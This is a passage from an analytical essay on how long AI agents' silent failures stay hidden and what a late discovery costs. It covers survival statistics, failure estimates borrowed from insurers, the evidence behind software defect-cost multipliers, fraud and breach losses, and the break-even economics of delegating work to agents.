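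Code can also survive because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to find and fix bugs in real projects, the lines that maintainers eventually repaired had stood unchanged for a median of 481 days at the point in the project's history where the agents began their search. The maintainers repaired them a median of 293 days after that point. A survival study that ended before the repair would have counted those lines as a success.

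*Will It Survive?* tests whether agent code lasts only because its defects surface late. If so, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes it eventually gets than they do for human code. The shares were close, at 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code. However, the test can pick up only defects that somebody had found and fixed by the end of 2025, and the study followed some of the code for just five months, so it can't rule out defects that take longer to appear.

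The best approximation to a detection delay comes from counting later fixes. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one. For 22.9% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, a later request labelled as a fix touched one of the same files within 30 days. An AI judge, checked against human reviewers, then assessed whether the second request in each pair corrected a mistake in the first, and found such a correction for 4.5% of the 4,505. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. This evidence that agent code needs more repairs is stronger than evidence from commit-message labels, because the study verified each fix individually.

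Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, but the study ignored anything after day 30, so it couldn't have found a delay of two months. If every mistake that eventually gets fixed had the same chance of being fixed each day, an average delay of about 11 days would put half of the month's fixes in the first week, and 93% of all eventual fixes would arrive by day 30. The bugs in *SWE-sweep* make that 93% hard to believe. More likely, some mistakes surface within days and others take a year or more, and a 30-day study records mainly the fast ones.

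Reverts, in which a project undoes a change, are another imperfect signal. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for them in the 90 days after each merge and found them for 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of those written by humans. The method searches commit messages, so it misses code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert. It also checks only the most-changed file in each pull request and may count reverts of other changes to that file. The rates differ enough between agents that a single figure for "AI code" would mislead a company that uses only one of them, but some of the difference may arise because developers give different agents different tasks.

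### Failures that nobody has found yet

When a study ends, some of what it follows will still be unresolved. In *Will It Survive?*, a line that nobody had changed by December 31, 2025 might have been changed the next day or might last for ten years. Statisticians call such an observation *right-censored*, meaning that its duration is known only to exceed some value. Survival analysis handles this well by counting a line followed for 200 days without a change as evidence about those 200 days, then dropping it from the calculation. Leaving out the unchanged lines altogether would make code look much shorter-lived than it is.

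Silent failures pose a worse problem. The researchers had a list of every line, including the unchanged ones, but no company has a list of its undiscovered failures, because they look like successes. An incident log therefore contains only failures that have surfaced, and it includes recent failures only if they surfaced quickly. Statisticians call this *right truncation*. Wu acknowledges that failures still silent at the end of the study are missing from the data and that the longest delays are unknown.

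The missing failures may well outnumber the recorded ones. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find in software projects with the bugs that maintainers later fix. About 85% of the agents' reports were valid, but only about 7% matched a bug in the reference set of later fixes. Extrapolating to ten years of fixes raised the estimated match to 21–27%. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Some of those bugs may never matter, but the agents were more likely than the maintainers to find logical errors that make a program behave in subtly incorrect ways, which are easy to miss in ordinary use.

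Truncation can also make an agent appear to improve. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs and finds that the share of pull requests with such a bug fell over time. Better models may be part of the reason, as the paper suggests. But people have also had the least time to find bugs in the newest pull requests, so the share would fall even if the agents had not changed.

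### Estimating how many failures are still hidden

Insurers have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but for which policyholders haven't yet filed claims. Actuaries call these claims *incurred but not reported* and estimate their number from how quickly claims arrived in earlier years. A company can estimate its agent's undiscovered failures the same way, from how quickly it found earlier ones.

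Suppose the company looks back on the agent's first four weeks, in which it did 400 tasks. Twelve of them failed silently, three in each week, although the company doesn't know this. Suppose also that the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of six weeks. This means that a hidden failure has the same chance of surfacing in any week, about 15%, however long it has already been hidden. The chance that a failure has surfaced by the time it is *a* weeks old is then:

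F(a) = 1 − e^(−a/6)

At the end of week 4, failures in the oldest tasks have had almost four weeks to be discovered, while those in the newest have had hardly any time. Averaging F over each week's tasks gives the following values.

| Week of the task | Tasks | Actual failures | Share surfaced so far | Failures known, on average | Apparent failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 44% | 1.3 | 1.3% |
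| 2 | 100 | 3 | 34% | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 22% | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 8% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| All | 400 | 12 | 27% | 3.2 | 0.8% |

The company knows of about three failures, so it calculates a failure rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 3%. The weekly figures also make the agent appear to get better every week, although it hasn't changed.

For work spread evenly over w weeks and an average delay of m weeks, the share that has surfaced by the end is:

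share surfaced = 1 − (m/w)(1 − e^(−w/m))

With m = 6 and w = 4, the share of failures that have surfaced is 27%. The company corrects its estimate by dividing the number of known failures by this share. Three known failures imply about 11 in total, or 2.8% of 400 tasks, which is close to the true rate. If the company waits another 12 weeks before counting, about 90% of the failures will have surfaced and the correction will be small, but by then it will have delegated another 1,200 tasks without a good estimate.

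The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Random variation alone makes a count of three compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8%. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed average delay. The same three known failures would imply a failure rate of 1.7% if the average were three weeks and 5.0% if it were 12 weeks.

The company can't estimate the average delay from its three known failures, because they are the ones that surfaced quickly. In this example, known failures would have taken only 1.2 weeks to surface on average, a fifth of the true figure. A manager who relied on the incident log would underestimate both the failure rate and the time to discovery, because the log omits failures that haven't surfaced yet.

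Insurers avoid this problem by looking at older groups whose claims have mostly arrived. The company could take tasks from last year and count how many failures it knew of when the tasks were four weeks old and how many it knows of now. If the numbers are 10 and 25, it would multiply the count for tasks that are now four weeks old by 2.5. This method needs no assumption about how the delays are distributed, but it does assume that failures surface at the same pace as last year. That stops being true if people start reading the output more carefully, the agent takes on a different kind of work, or a new model makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

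The company should also allow for outputs that go out of use. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) gives the example of a line that somebody rewrites in its second year, in a project that researchers observe for ten years. Counting the remaining eight years as survival makes the code look safer than it was, because nobody could remove a line that no longer existed. Similarly, if the company withdraws a report after two weeks, users had only two weeks to find a mistake in it, however long ago the agent wrote it.

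Neither the formula nor the comparison with last year can detect failures that would never surface without a check. To measure those, the company needs to check a random sample of tasks, as it would to estimate its failure rate, and also record whether anyone had already reported each failure. Suppose it samples tasks that are eight weeks old and finds eight failures, six of which had been reported. Then about three quarters of failures surface within eight weeks, close to the 74% expected with an average delay of six weeks. Repeating this with tasks of different ages would show the whole distribution of delays, including the share of failures that stay hidden indefinitely. Eight failures are too few for a precise estimate, and at a 3% failure rate the company would have to check about 270 tasks to find even that many.

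Like the Wilson interval, the calculation assumes that failures are independent. If one standing fault had caused all 12, the company would probably know of all of them or none, and hardly ever of three. The company should therefore count each standing fault once and measure the delay in discovering it from the day it began.

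## Pricing a late discovery

Once a company knows roughly how long its agent's failures stay hidden, it can work out what the delay costs. The running example assumes that a repair costs $300 whenever it happens and that each week of delay adds $400. The best data on how repair costs change with delay suggest that they stay nearly flat, so where delay is very expensive, it is mostly for reasons other than the repair. A well-known rule in software engineering holds that a defect costs 50 to 200 times as much to repair when people find it late, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. If the rule held here, the $300 repair would grow to between $15,000 and $60,000, and almost any amount of early checking would pay for itself.

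### Where the multipliers come from

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix later in a project. The best-known version of this finding is in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, where he plotted the relative cost of fixing a defect against the project phase in which the team fixed it, using data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For large projects, the plotted cost rises about a hundredfold before the software reaches its users. The line for small projects is flatter. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) revisits this plot before testing the rule on newer data.

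The range of 50 to 200 comes from a 1988 article by Boehm and Philip Papaccio. Steve McConnell repeated it for working programmers in *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs* (Windows Tech Journal, 1997) and explained why it should be true. One sentence in a requirements document can turn into several design diagrams, then hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of documentation, so a mistake found before any of these exist can be fixed by changing one sentence.

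Boehm later qualified the rule. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design, and pointed out that they had added the word "often". For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio nearer 5 to 1. They also thought good architecture could lower the ratio considerably for large critical systems by confining most fixes to small modules.

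Another popular set of multipliers has much weaker support. A textbook by Roger Pressman gives the cost of correcting an error as 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Its source is 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit found in the research note *Rubric* that this institute was a training programme for IBM's employees and did no research of its own. It's unclear whether the ratios were ever based on project data, and any such data would date from 1981 at the latest and possibly from the 1960s. Hillel Wayne concludes in Computer Things' "I ****ing hate Science" (2021) that the ratios are made up, as far as anybody knows. The software company Synopsys has nonetheless cited the institute for the claim that a bug costs six times more to fix in implementation than in design.

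Menzies and colleagues searched the literature for better evidence and found only nine sources with real project data, including the four in Boehm's book. They could no longer get the underlying numbers for most of these. Most citations led back to Boehm's book. A NASA report listed nine references in support of the rule, but only Boehm's book was based on real projects. Four of the other references were fictitious examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

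People believed the rule anyway. When Menzies and colleagues asked software practitioners to rate 11 supposed laws of their field, they agreed most with the claim that requirements errors cost the most to fix in production. Wilson (2021), reviewing the study under its own title, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, checked the four software engineering textbooks still on the shelf and found that all four taught that the cost grows exponentially.

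### What 171 projects showed

The projects ran between 2006 and 2014 and produced software for banks, medical devices, engineering design and many other uses. All followed the Team Software Process, a method in which developers time their tasks as they work, excluding interruptions. When a mistake got past the phase where somebody made it, the developer recorded that phase, the phase where the team removed the mistake, and the time spent. The database that supplied the projects holds 47,376 of these records.

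Menzies and colleagues calculated the time per defect by dividing the length of a work session by the number of defects the team removed in it. If a two-hour inspection led to ten corrections, each one counted as 12 minutes. The time includes finding the problem and validating the fix as well as changing the product. It also includes overhead such as running a slow test suite, which makes late fixes look slower than they are and biases the comparison towards finding the old effect.

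They then sorted the defects by the phase in which each mistake entered the project and compared how long fixes took in different removal phases. They counted two removal phases as different only if a resampling test separated them with 99% confidence. The gap also had to be large enough that a random fix from the slower phase would take longer than one from the faster phase at least 60% of the time. The medians, in minutes per defect, were:

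| Where the mistake entered | Earliest check with enough data | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Only one difference passed both tests, the rise from 8 to 24 minutes for planning mistakes that survived until unit testing. Menzies and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent or substantial increase. They seem right that there is no substantial one, but the table shows signs of a small one. Integration testing took 40% to 154% longer than the earliest check in all four rows that include it, though some of that may be the overhead of running the tests.

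In about 7,500 fixes from one avionics project, Shape of Code's *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020) also found that fixes took slightly longer when more phases separated the mistake from its discovery. But the number of phases explained only 6% of the variation in repair time. Accounting for who made the fix as well raised that to 14%, and the slowest people took about twice as long as the fastest.

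Menzies and colleagues offer five possible but untested explanations for the missing effect. It may be a relic of the punch-card era, it may appear only in some projects, or it may be confined to very large systems. Modern development methods, which expect teams to revise earlier work, may have removed it, or modern tools may have made large revisions easy.

Project size seems the most promising of these explanations. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code, whereas Boehm's steep line came from large systems. Boehm and Basili had already lowered the ratio to about 5 to 1 for fixes made after delivery in small systems. A factor of one to three before delivery isn't far from that.

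The study has other limits. Two of its authors worked for the institute that developed the Team Software Process, and teams that choose such a disciplined method may be better than most at containing mistakes. The medians also don't reflect rare disasters, which add to a company's costs. Even the 90th percentile, which rose from 42 to 126 minutes for requirements mistakes that lasted until system testing, wouldn't reflect a one-in-a-hundred mistake that forced a team to rewrite a product. The study also didn't separate severe defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were documentation changes.

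Delay can also appear to make defects harder to fix when the defects found late are a harder kind. Wayne cites research by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six or more days to fix were problems such as features that interfered with one another or unacceptable performance across a whole system. Such bugs are hard to see until the parts run together, so teams tend to find them late, but they would probably have been hard to fix at any time.

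### Repair, continuing harm and rework

None of the data from the 171 projects comes from after delivery. Nobody was yet using the software, so a defect couldn't send a wrong invoice or lead a customer to make a bad decision. Yet this is the period that matters most to someone who discovers an agent's failure months after relying on its work. To price that discovery, it helps to separate three costs:

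total cost = repair + continuing harm + rework

*Repair* is the effort of finding the cause and correcting the faulty output or process. *Continuing harm* is the damage the failure does while it is live. *Rework* is the effort of redoing whatever people or other agents have built on it.

A late discovery can mean more rework even when the repair itself takes no longer. In the biology lab, a mix-up between Python and MATLAB shifted every label by one video frame. The repair is to add or subtract one, which takes as long in the sixth month as on the first day. There may be no continuing harm if nobody acts on the results, but the rework grows with every analysis that uses the labels.

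Menzies and colleagues measured only the repair. Their figures include some rework inside the project if developers logged the time they spent changing code based on a bad requirement. The figures exclude any rework by customers and any harm from the error.

The older multipliers appear to mix all three. An IBM white paper repeats a ratio of 200 to 1 and attributes it partly to the need to correct "subsequent investments in the error", which includes redesigning code, rewriting documentation and replacing software in the field. Menzies and colleagues couldn't tell whether "cost" in two of Boehm's four original sources meant working hours or the whole bill, including materials and travel. The whole bill could rise a hundredfold after delivery even if the repair itself took no longer.

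This resolves only part of the conflict. In Boehm's plot, the cost rises a hundredfold before delivery, when there is no harm to users yet, and the newer study found nothing close to that for the same period. The two disagree about costs before delivery, at least for small and medium-sized projects. The newer figures deserve more weight because Menzies and colleagues published their data.

For the running example, this supports keeping the repair cost at $300 no matter how late the failure is discovered. If agents can also write the fixes, the repair may cost even less. The $400 a week has to come from continuing harm and rework, and software studies provide little evidence about either.

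### Losses from fraud and data breaches

Fraud cases are a useful source on continuing harm because investigators record both how much an organisation lost and how long the fraud had been running. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Half of the frauds lasted at least 12 months before anyone detected them. The last column of the table divides each median loss by the midpoint of its duration range, so it is only a rough guide.

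| Time until detection | Share of cases | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 | $13,300 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $9,700 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $14,700 |
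| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | – |

For frauds lasting up to about four years, losses are roughly proportional to the time before discovery. ACFE calculates an overall rate of $9,400 a month and interprets it as what each further month undetected costs the organisation. Some of the relationship must be causal, because a thief who keeps stealing takes more in two years than in one. But the figures come from comparing different frauds, not from tracking each one month by month.

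Long and short frauds also differ in who commits them. Owners and executives took a median of $475,000 over 23 months, and ordinary employees took $50,000 over eight. People with more authority can steal faster and can probably hide it better, so duration and loss would be linked even if delay did no harm. Median loss can also vary when median duration does not. Frauds by one person and by three or more people both lasted a median of 12 months, but the median loss was $55,000 for one person and $324,000 for the larger groups. Across the last three editions of the report, the median duration stayed at 12 months, while the median loss rose from $117,000 to $145,000 and then fell to $104,000.

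The bias could also run the other way. A larger theft is easier to see in the accounts, so someone may notice it sooner, and that would make the estimated cost of delay too low. It's hard to say which bias is stronger. The $9,400 is best read as a description of typical cases, not as the exact amount a company would save by finding its next fraud a month earlier.

Time and cost are much less closely linked in data breaches than in frauds. The Ponemon Institute's annual study for IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), breaches that organisations identified and contained within 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, while longer ones cost $5.65 million, or 31% more. By comparison, the median loss in the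 longest frauds was 28 times that in the shortest. Comparing two broad groups tends to understate the range, but most of a breach's cost seems to arise even when the response is fairly quick.

SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes the gap "almost entirely" to speed and describes a cost cliff at 200 days, but two averages can't establish either point. The study divides its cases at 200 days, and a smooth rise in cost would produce the same averages. Complexity may also make breaches both last longer and cost more. Breaches involving data in several locations took 256 days on average, compared with 247 for all breaches. The total cost also includes detection and escalation, so a longer investigation itself adds to the total.

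The breach figures also aren't detection delays as defined here, because the 247 days include 64 days of containment after the organisation had identified the breach. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the cost of the average breach at $1,100 an hour, which is roughly $4.99 million divided by the hours in the other 183 days. Someone deciding how much to spend on faster detection needs the cost of one more hour of delay, which could be far lower than this average.

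### Four shapes for the cost-of-delay curve

Evidence from other fields can't supply a company's own numbers, but it does help with the shape of the curve, which often matters more than the exact weekly cost. The simplest curve is flat:

C(T) = R

Here C(T) is the total cost and R is the cost of repair. The curve is flat for a failure that nobody acts on or builds on, such as an error in an unused draft, so finding it sooner saves nothing. In O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?*, Boehm quotes Kent Beck, who made a nearly flat curve the premise of the development method Extreme Programming. Beck argued that if changes cost little more later on, a team should make decisions as late as it can.

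The running example uses a linear curve, in which each week adds the same amount *h*:

C(T) = R + hT

With R = $300, h = $400 and an average delay of six weeks, a failure costs $2,700 on average. A manager who used the 1.2-week average delay calculated earlier from a four-week-old incident log would put the cost at only $780.

Some failures become much more expensive at a particular moment, because somebody takes a step that they can't undo. If that happens D weeks after the failure and adds a cost J, the curve jumps:

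C(T) = R + hT before week D, and R + hT + J from then on

Suppose an agent corrupts a table of customer records and the company keeps its backups for four weeks. If the company discovers the failure within four weeks, it can restore the table from a backup. After that, it has to reconstruct the records by hand for $20,000. If the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with an average of m weeks, the chance that the failure is still hidden after D weeks is e^(−D/m). With an average delay of six weeks, the chance that it is still hidden after four weeks is 51%, so reconstruction adds about $10,300 to the expected cost. Reducing the average delay to three weeks would lower this to about $5,300. Any other measure that brought half of the late discoveries within the backup period would save about as much, and keeping the backups for longer might be the cheapest.

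A standing fault can produce a *quadratic* curve, in which the cost grows with the square of the delay. Suppose the fault makes r bad outputs a week, and each one costs c dollars a week until somebody corrects it. After t weeks there are rt bad outputs in use, so together they cost crt dollars a week. Adding this up from the start of the fault to its discovery at T gives:

∫₀ᵀ crt dt = crT²/2

The same result follows without calculus. The fault has produced rT bad outputs by the time of discovery. The oldest has cost cT dollars and the newest has cost nothing, so the average cost per output is cT/2. Multiplying this by the number of outputs gives a total cost of crT²/2.

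Suppose 10 of the company's 100 weekly tasks depend on a tool that has stopped saving its results. Each bad output costs $400 a week and $300 to repair, as in the running example.

| Weeks until discovery | Bad outputs | Continuing cost, crT²/2 | Repairs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 20 | $8,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| 4 | 40 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $44,000 |
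| 8 | 80 | $128,000 | $24,000 | $152,000 |

In the first week, repairs make up most of the total. By the eighth, the continuing cost is more than five times the repair cost, and a ninth week would add another $37,000. The timing of inspections therefore matters a great deal for standing faults.

With a quadratic curve, the average delay is no longer enough to calculate the average cost. If every such fault lasted exactly six weeks, each would have a continuing cost of $72,000. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with the same average, the expected cost is crm², or $144,000. The few faults that last for months account for the difference. A company that uses its average delay in the formula would therefore underestimate the cost by half, even if that average is correct.

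The quadratic formula applies only while each bad output keeps doing harm. If each one does a single harm of b dollars and then stops, the cost after T weeks is brT, which is linear. Fraud is roughly like this, since each theft takes a sum that doesn't grow afterwards, and that may be why the monthly loss in ACFE's cases stays fairly steady for the first four years. Many outputs also go out of use. If each bad output matters for only L weeks, the number in use stops growing at rL, and for longer delays the cost is:

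crL(T − L/2)

With outputs that matter for four weeks, the continuing cost in the table's last row would fall from $128,000 to $96,000.

### Why an agent's speed matters

The rate r is the number of outputs a process makes each week multiplied by the share that the fault spoils. An agent that works faster than a person, runs overnight or runs as several copies makes more outputs, so the same mistake spoils more of them before anyone notices. Suppose an employee and an agent both misread a rule that applies to a tenth of their work. The employee does 20 tasks a week and the agent does 100. After four weeks, the continuing cost is $6,400 for the employee and $32,000 for the agent. For the agent's fault to cost no more than the employee's, the company would have to discover it within 4/√5 weeks, or about 12 and a half days.

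Parallel copies can also make a fault more widespread. Five employees might interpret an ambiguous instruction differently, and their disagreement could alert somebody. Copies of one agent with the same instructions are more likely to make the same mistake, so their outputs will agree.

Speed can help with discovery, though, because more bad outputs give people more chances to notice one. Suppose one bad output in ten leads to a complaint, and the complaint comes immediately. The company would then wait a week on average for the first complaint with ten bad outputs a week, and a fifth of a week with 50. If these averages are treated as exact, the faster agent's fault would do less total damage, $400 compared with $2,000.

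That advantage mostly disappears when feedback is slow. If customers can't see the problem until a statement arrives four weeks later, discovery takes five weeks for the slower agent and 4.2 for the faster one. The continuing cost is $50,000 for the slower agent and about $176,000 for the faster one. A fault that only a monthly reconciliation can reveal removes even more of the advantage, because the reconciliation date doesn't depend on how much the agent has done.

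### Pricing a company's own failures

The comparisons between short and long frauds are hard to interpret because they involve different frauds. A company can avoid this problem by taking one past failure and estimating what it would have cost if discovered on each of several dates. The people who use the output usually need to make these estimates, since they know what they would have done with it by each date.

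Suppose an agent enters a supplier's cost too low in a price list, so the company underprices a product and loses $400 a week. In week 6, a salesperson uses the list to sign a fixed-price contract that will lose $10,000. In week 12, the finance team uses the same figures to build a forecast that would cost $600 to redo.

| Date of discovery | Repair | Continuing harm | Contract and rework | Total |
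| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same day | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| Week 4 | $300 | $1,600 | $0 | $1,900 |
| Week 8 | $300 | $3,200 | $10,000 | $13,500 |
| Week 13 | $300 | $5,200 | $10,600 | $16,100 |

These are estimates of events that didn't happen, and people will disagree about items such as lost goodwill, but a rough range is often enough. Even if the contract lost only $5,000, that would equal twelve and a half weeks of underpricing, so the company should concentrate on having someone check the price list before a salesperson commits to its prices.

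## Deciding whether a task is worth delegating

Once a company can price a late discovery, it can work out whether to hand over a task at all. Delegating saves the cost of doing the work by hand, less the cost of running the agent. Against that saving, the company has to set what silent failures will eventually cost. If nobody reviews the work before use, and each failure costs R to repair plus h for every week until discovery, the value of delegating one task is:

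value = hand cost − agent cost − p(R + hT)

Here p is the silent failure rate and T is the average detection delay in weeks. With the numbers from the running example, this becomes:

200 − 10 − 0.03(300 + 400T) = 181 − 12T dollars

Delegating a task would be worth $181 if failures surfaced immediately. Each week of delay reduces that value by $12, so it reaches zero at about 15 weeks. The agent's error rate stays at 3%, and only the time to discovery varies. At the six-week average used earlier, delegating a task is worth $109.

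The company can also express this limit as a cost per failure. The agent fails silently once in about 33 tasks and saves $190 per task, so the company saves $6,333 for every failure. Delegation pays as long as the average failure costs less than that. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the break-even defect cost and measures it in minutes of work. The figure is useful when a company can't estimate the cost of a failure closely, because it only has to judge whether that cost is above or below $6,333.

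The break-even delay depends heavily on the failure rate. Six failures in the sample of 200 tasks were compatible with a rate from 1.4% to 6.4%. The break-even delay is 33 weeks at the lower rate and about seven at the higher. With a six-week delay, the company would gain even at 6.4%, though only $17 a task. With a ten-week delay, it would gain $61 a task at 3% but lose $85 at 6.4%, so it would need a larger sample before deciding. The formula leaves out review before use, which costs money but catches some failures.

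### Comparing the agent with a person

So far the example has assumed that people never fail silently. Suppose instead that they do so in 1% of tasks, and that their failures cost as much and stay hidden as long as the agent's. The company would have had those failures anyway, so only the extra 2% counts against the agent:

190 − 0.02(300 + 400T) = 184 − 8T dollars

Delegation is now worthwhile if failures are discovered within 23 weeks. If people failed as often as the agent, delegation would be worth $190 a task no matter how long discovery took. If people failed more often than the agent, delegation would be worth more the longer discovery took.

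Assuming equal delays may unfairly favor the agent. Someone who did the work by hand remembers the doubtful decisions and may spot a mistake the following week, while nobody may have read the agent's version closely. If people's mistakes surfaced after two weeks on average, each would cost $1,100, and the limit for the agent would fall back to 16 weeks.

People's error rates can also be far above 1%. Lijo recalculates an experiment with consultants, using a task that the experimenters chose because GPT-4 handled it badly:

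| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants who had the overview saved 11.5 minutes each and gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred than the group without AI. Using GPT-4 therefore saved them time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. A manager who attributed all their errors to the AI, ignoring the 15.5% error rate of consultants without it, would set the limit at 29 minutes. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence about current agents, but the same calculation applies to them.

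A company can get its own human baseline by including tasks done by people in the random sample it checks. The checker shouldn't know whether a person or an agent did each task, since someone who expects agents to make mistakes will probably look harder for them in the agents' work.

### When the average delay misleads

If the cost of a failure rises linearly with the time it takes to surface, the formula depends only on the average delay. For example, if ten failures all surface after six weeks, their total cost is the same as if five surfaced immediately and five after 12 weeks.

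Some tasks may not be worth delegating even when the average task is. Suppose that failures surface after two weeks in 80 of the 100 weekly tasks and after 22 weeks in the other 20. The average is still six weeks and the average value is still $109, but each of the 80 is worth $157 and each of the 20 loses $83. Having people do those 20 would save the company $1,660 a week, so the company should work out the value separately for each kind of task.

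The average time to discovery is also not enough to decide whether to delegate if the cost of a failure jumps after a certain delay. Suppose a failure still hidden after ten weeks gets into a regulatory filing, which costs $20,000 to correct. If every failure surfaced after exactly six weeks, none would reach the filing and delegation would be worth $109 a task. If the delays instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average, 19% of failures would stay hidden for more than ten weeks. Correcting filings would then add $113 to the expected cost of each task, and the company would lose about $4 a task.

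Rare, very large losses are harder to allow for, because a company's records may not contain any. Suppose one silent failure in 200 costs an extra $1 million, perhaps because it leads to a product recall. That adds $150 to the expected cost of each task and turns the $109 gain into a $41 loss. At 100 tasks a week, the company would have about 156 silent failures in a year and a 46% chance that none of them cost the extra $1 million. In that case, its records would show a profit of about $567,000, even after every failure had surfaced.

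By the 3/n rule, even if none of 156 failures was a disaster, as many as 2% of failures could still be disasters. A manager therefore can't rely on what past failures have cost and has to consider how much damage the worst failure in a given task could do. A company that couldn't survive a $1 million loss should give that loss more weight than its expected value, and may refuse the task even when the formula gives a positive result.

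### Why a trial looks too good

Lijo describes two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving the errors in. Lijo describes the 28-minute difference as borrowed time, because the errors may cause more work later, and how much depends on who finds them.

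A company's accounts work like the second analyst's stopwatch. They record the $190 saving on the day the agent delivers the work, but the cost of a failure only when somebody finds it. The figures below are averages for a hypothetical 13-week trial with 1,300 tasks, 39 of which fail silently, assuming the delays before discovery follow an exponential distribution.

| | Six-week average delay | 20-week average delay |
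| --- | --- | --- |
| Savings booked | $247,000 | $247,000 |
| Cost of failures found by week 13 | $35,000 | $19,000 |
| Apparent profit at week 13 | $212,000 | $228,000 |
| Profit after every failure has surfaced | $142,000 | −$77,000 |

At the end of the trial, the unprofitable arrangement looks better than the profitable one because fewer of its failures have been found. A manager who compared two uses of the agent this way would expand the unprofitable one.

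The remedy is to record each task's expected failure cost on the day of delivery, as an insurer does with expected claims. With a six-week delay, that cost is 3% of $2,700, or $81, so the company would book a gain of $109 instead of $190. The estimate has to allow for undiscovered failures, because one based only on the incident log would be far too low.

If the company delegates the same amount every week for long enough, the losses it discovers each week roughly match the ones it is creating, and ordinary accounts correctly show whether delegation is worthwhile. While a company keeps expanding delegation, its accounts overstate the benefit because they compare savings from this month's large workload with losses from the smaller workload of months ago. The manager who ran the trial may also have moved on by the time the losses are discovered.

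### How much time agents save

The $190 saving is itself a generous assumption, because it leaves out the time people spend on a delegated task writing instructions, answering questions and correcting mistakes.

METR's first developer trial is the best-known measurement. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI allowed on a random selection, and took 19% longer when they could use it. That figure describes a typical task. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI increased total hours by 24%, more than the typical task time, mainly because task times varied more when AI was allowed. The data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. These results are now dated, since the developers used the tools of early 2025.

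METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had been in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these likely lower bounds on the time saved because the trial missed the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

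A study of METR's own staff gives much higher figures. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven people using Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and time savings based on these estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats this as a soft upper bound, partly because people use agents for optional work they would otherwise have skipped. The estimates may also be too high because the judge was instructed to count a task as a success if the user moved on without complaining, so a silent failure would have counted as time saved.

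METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the workers' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value they produced, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Such estimates may be too high. In the early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

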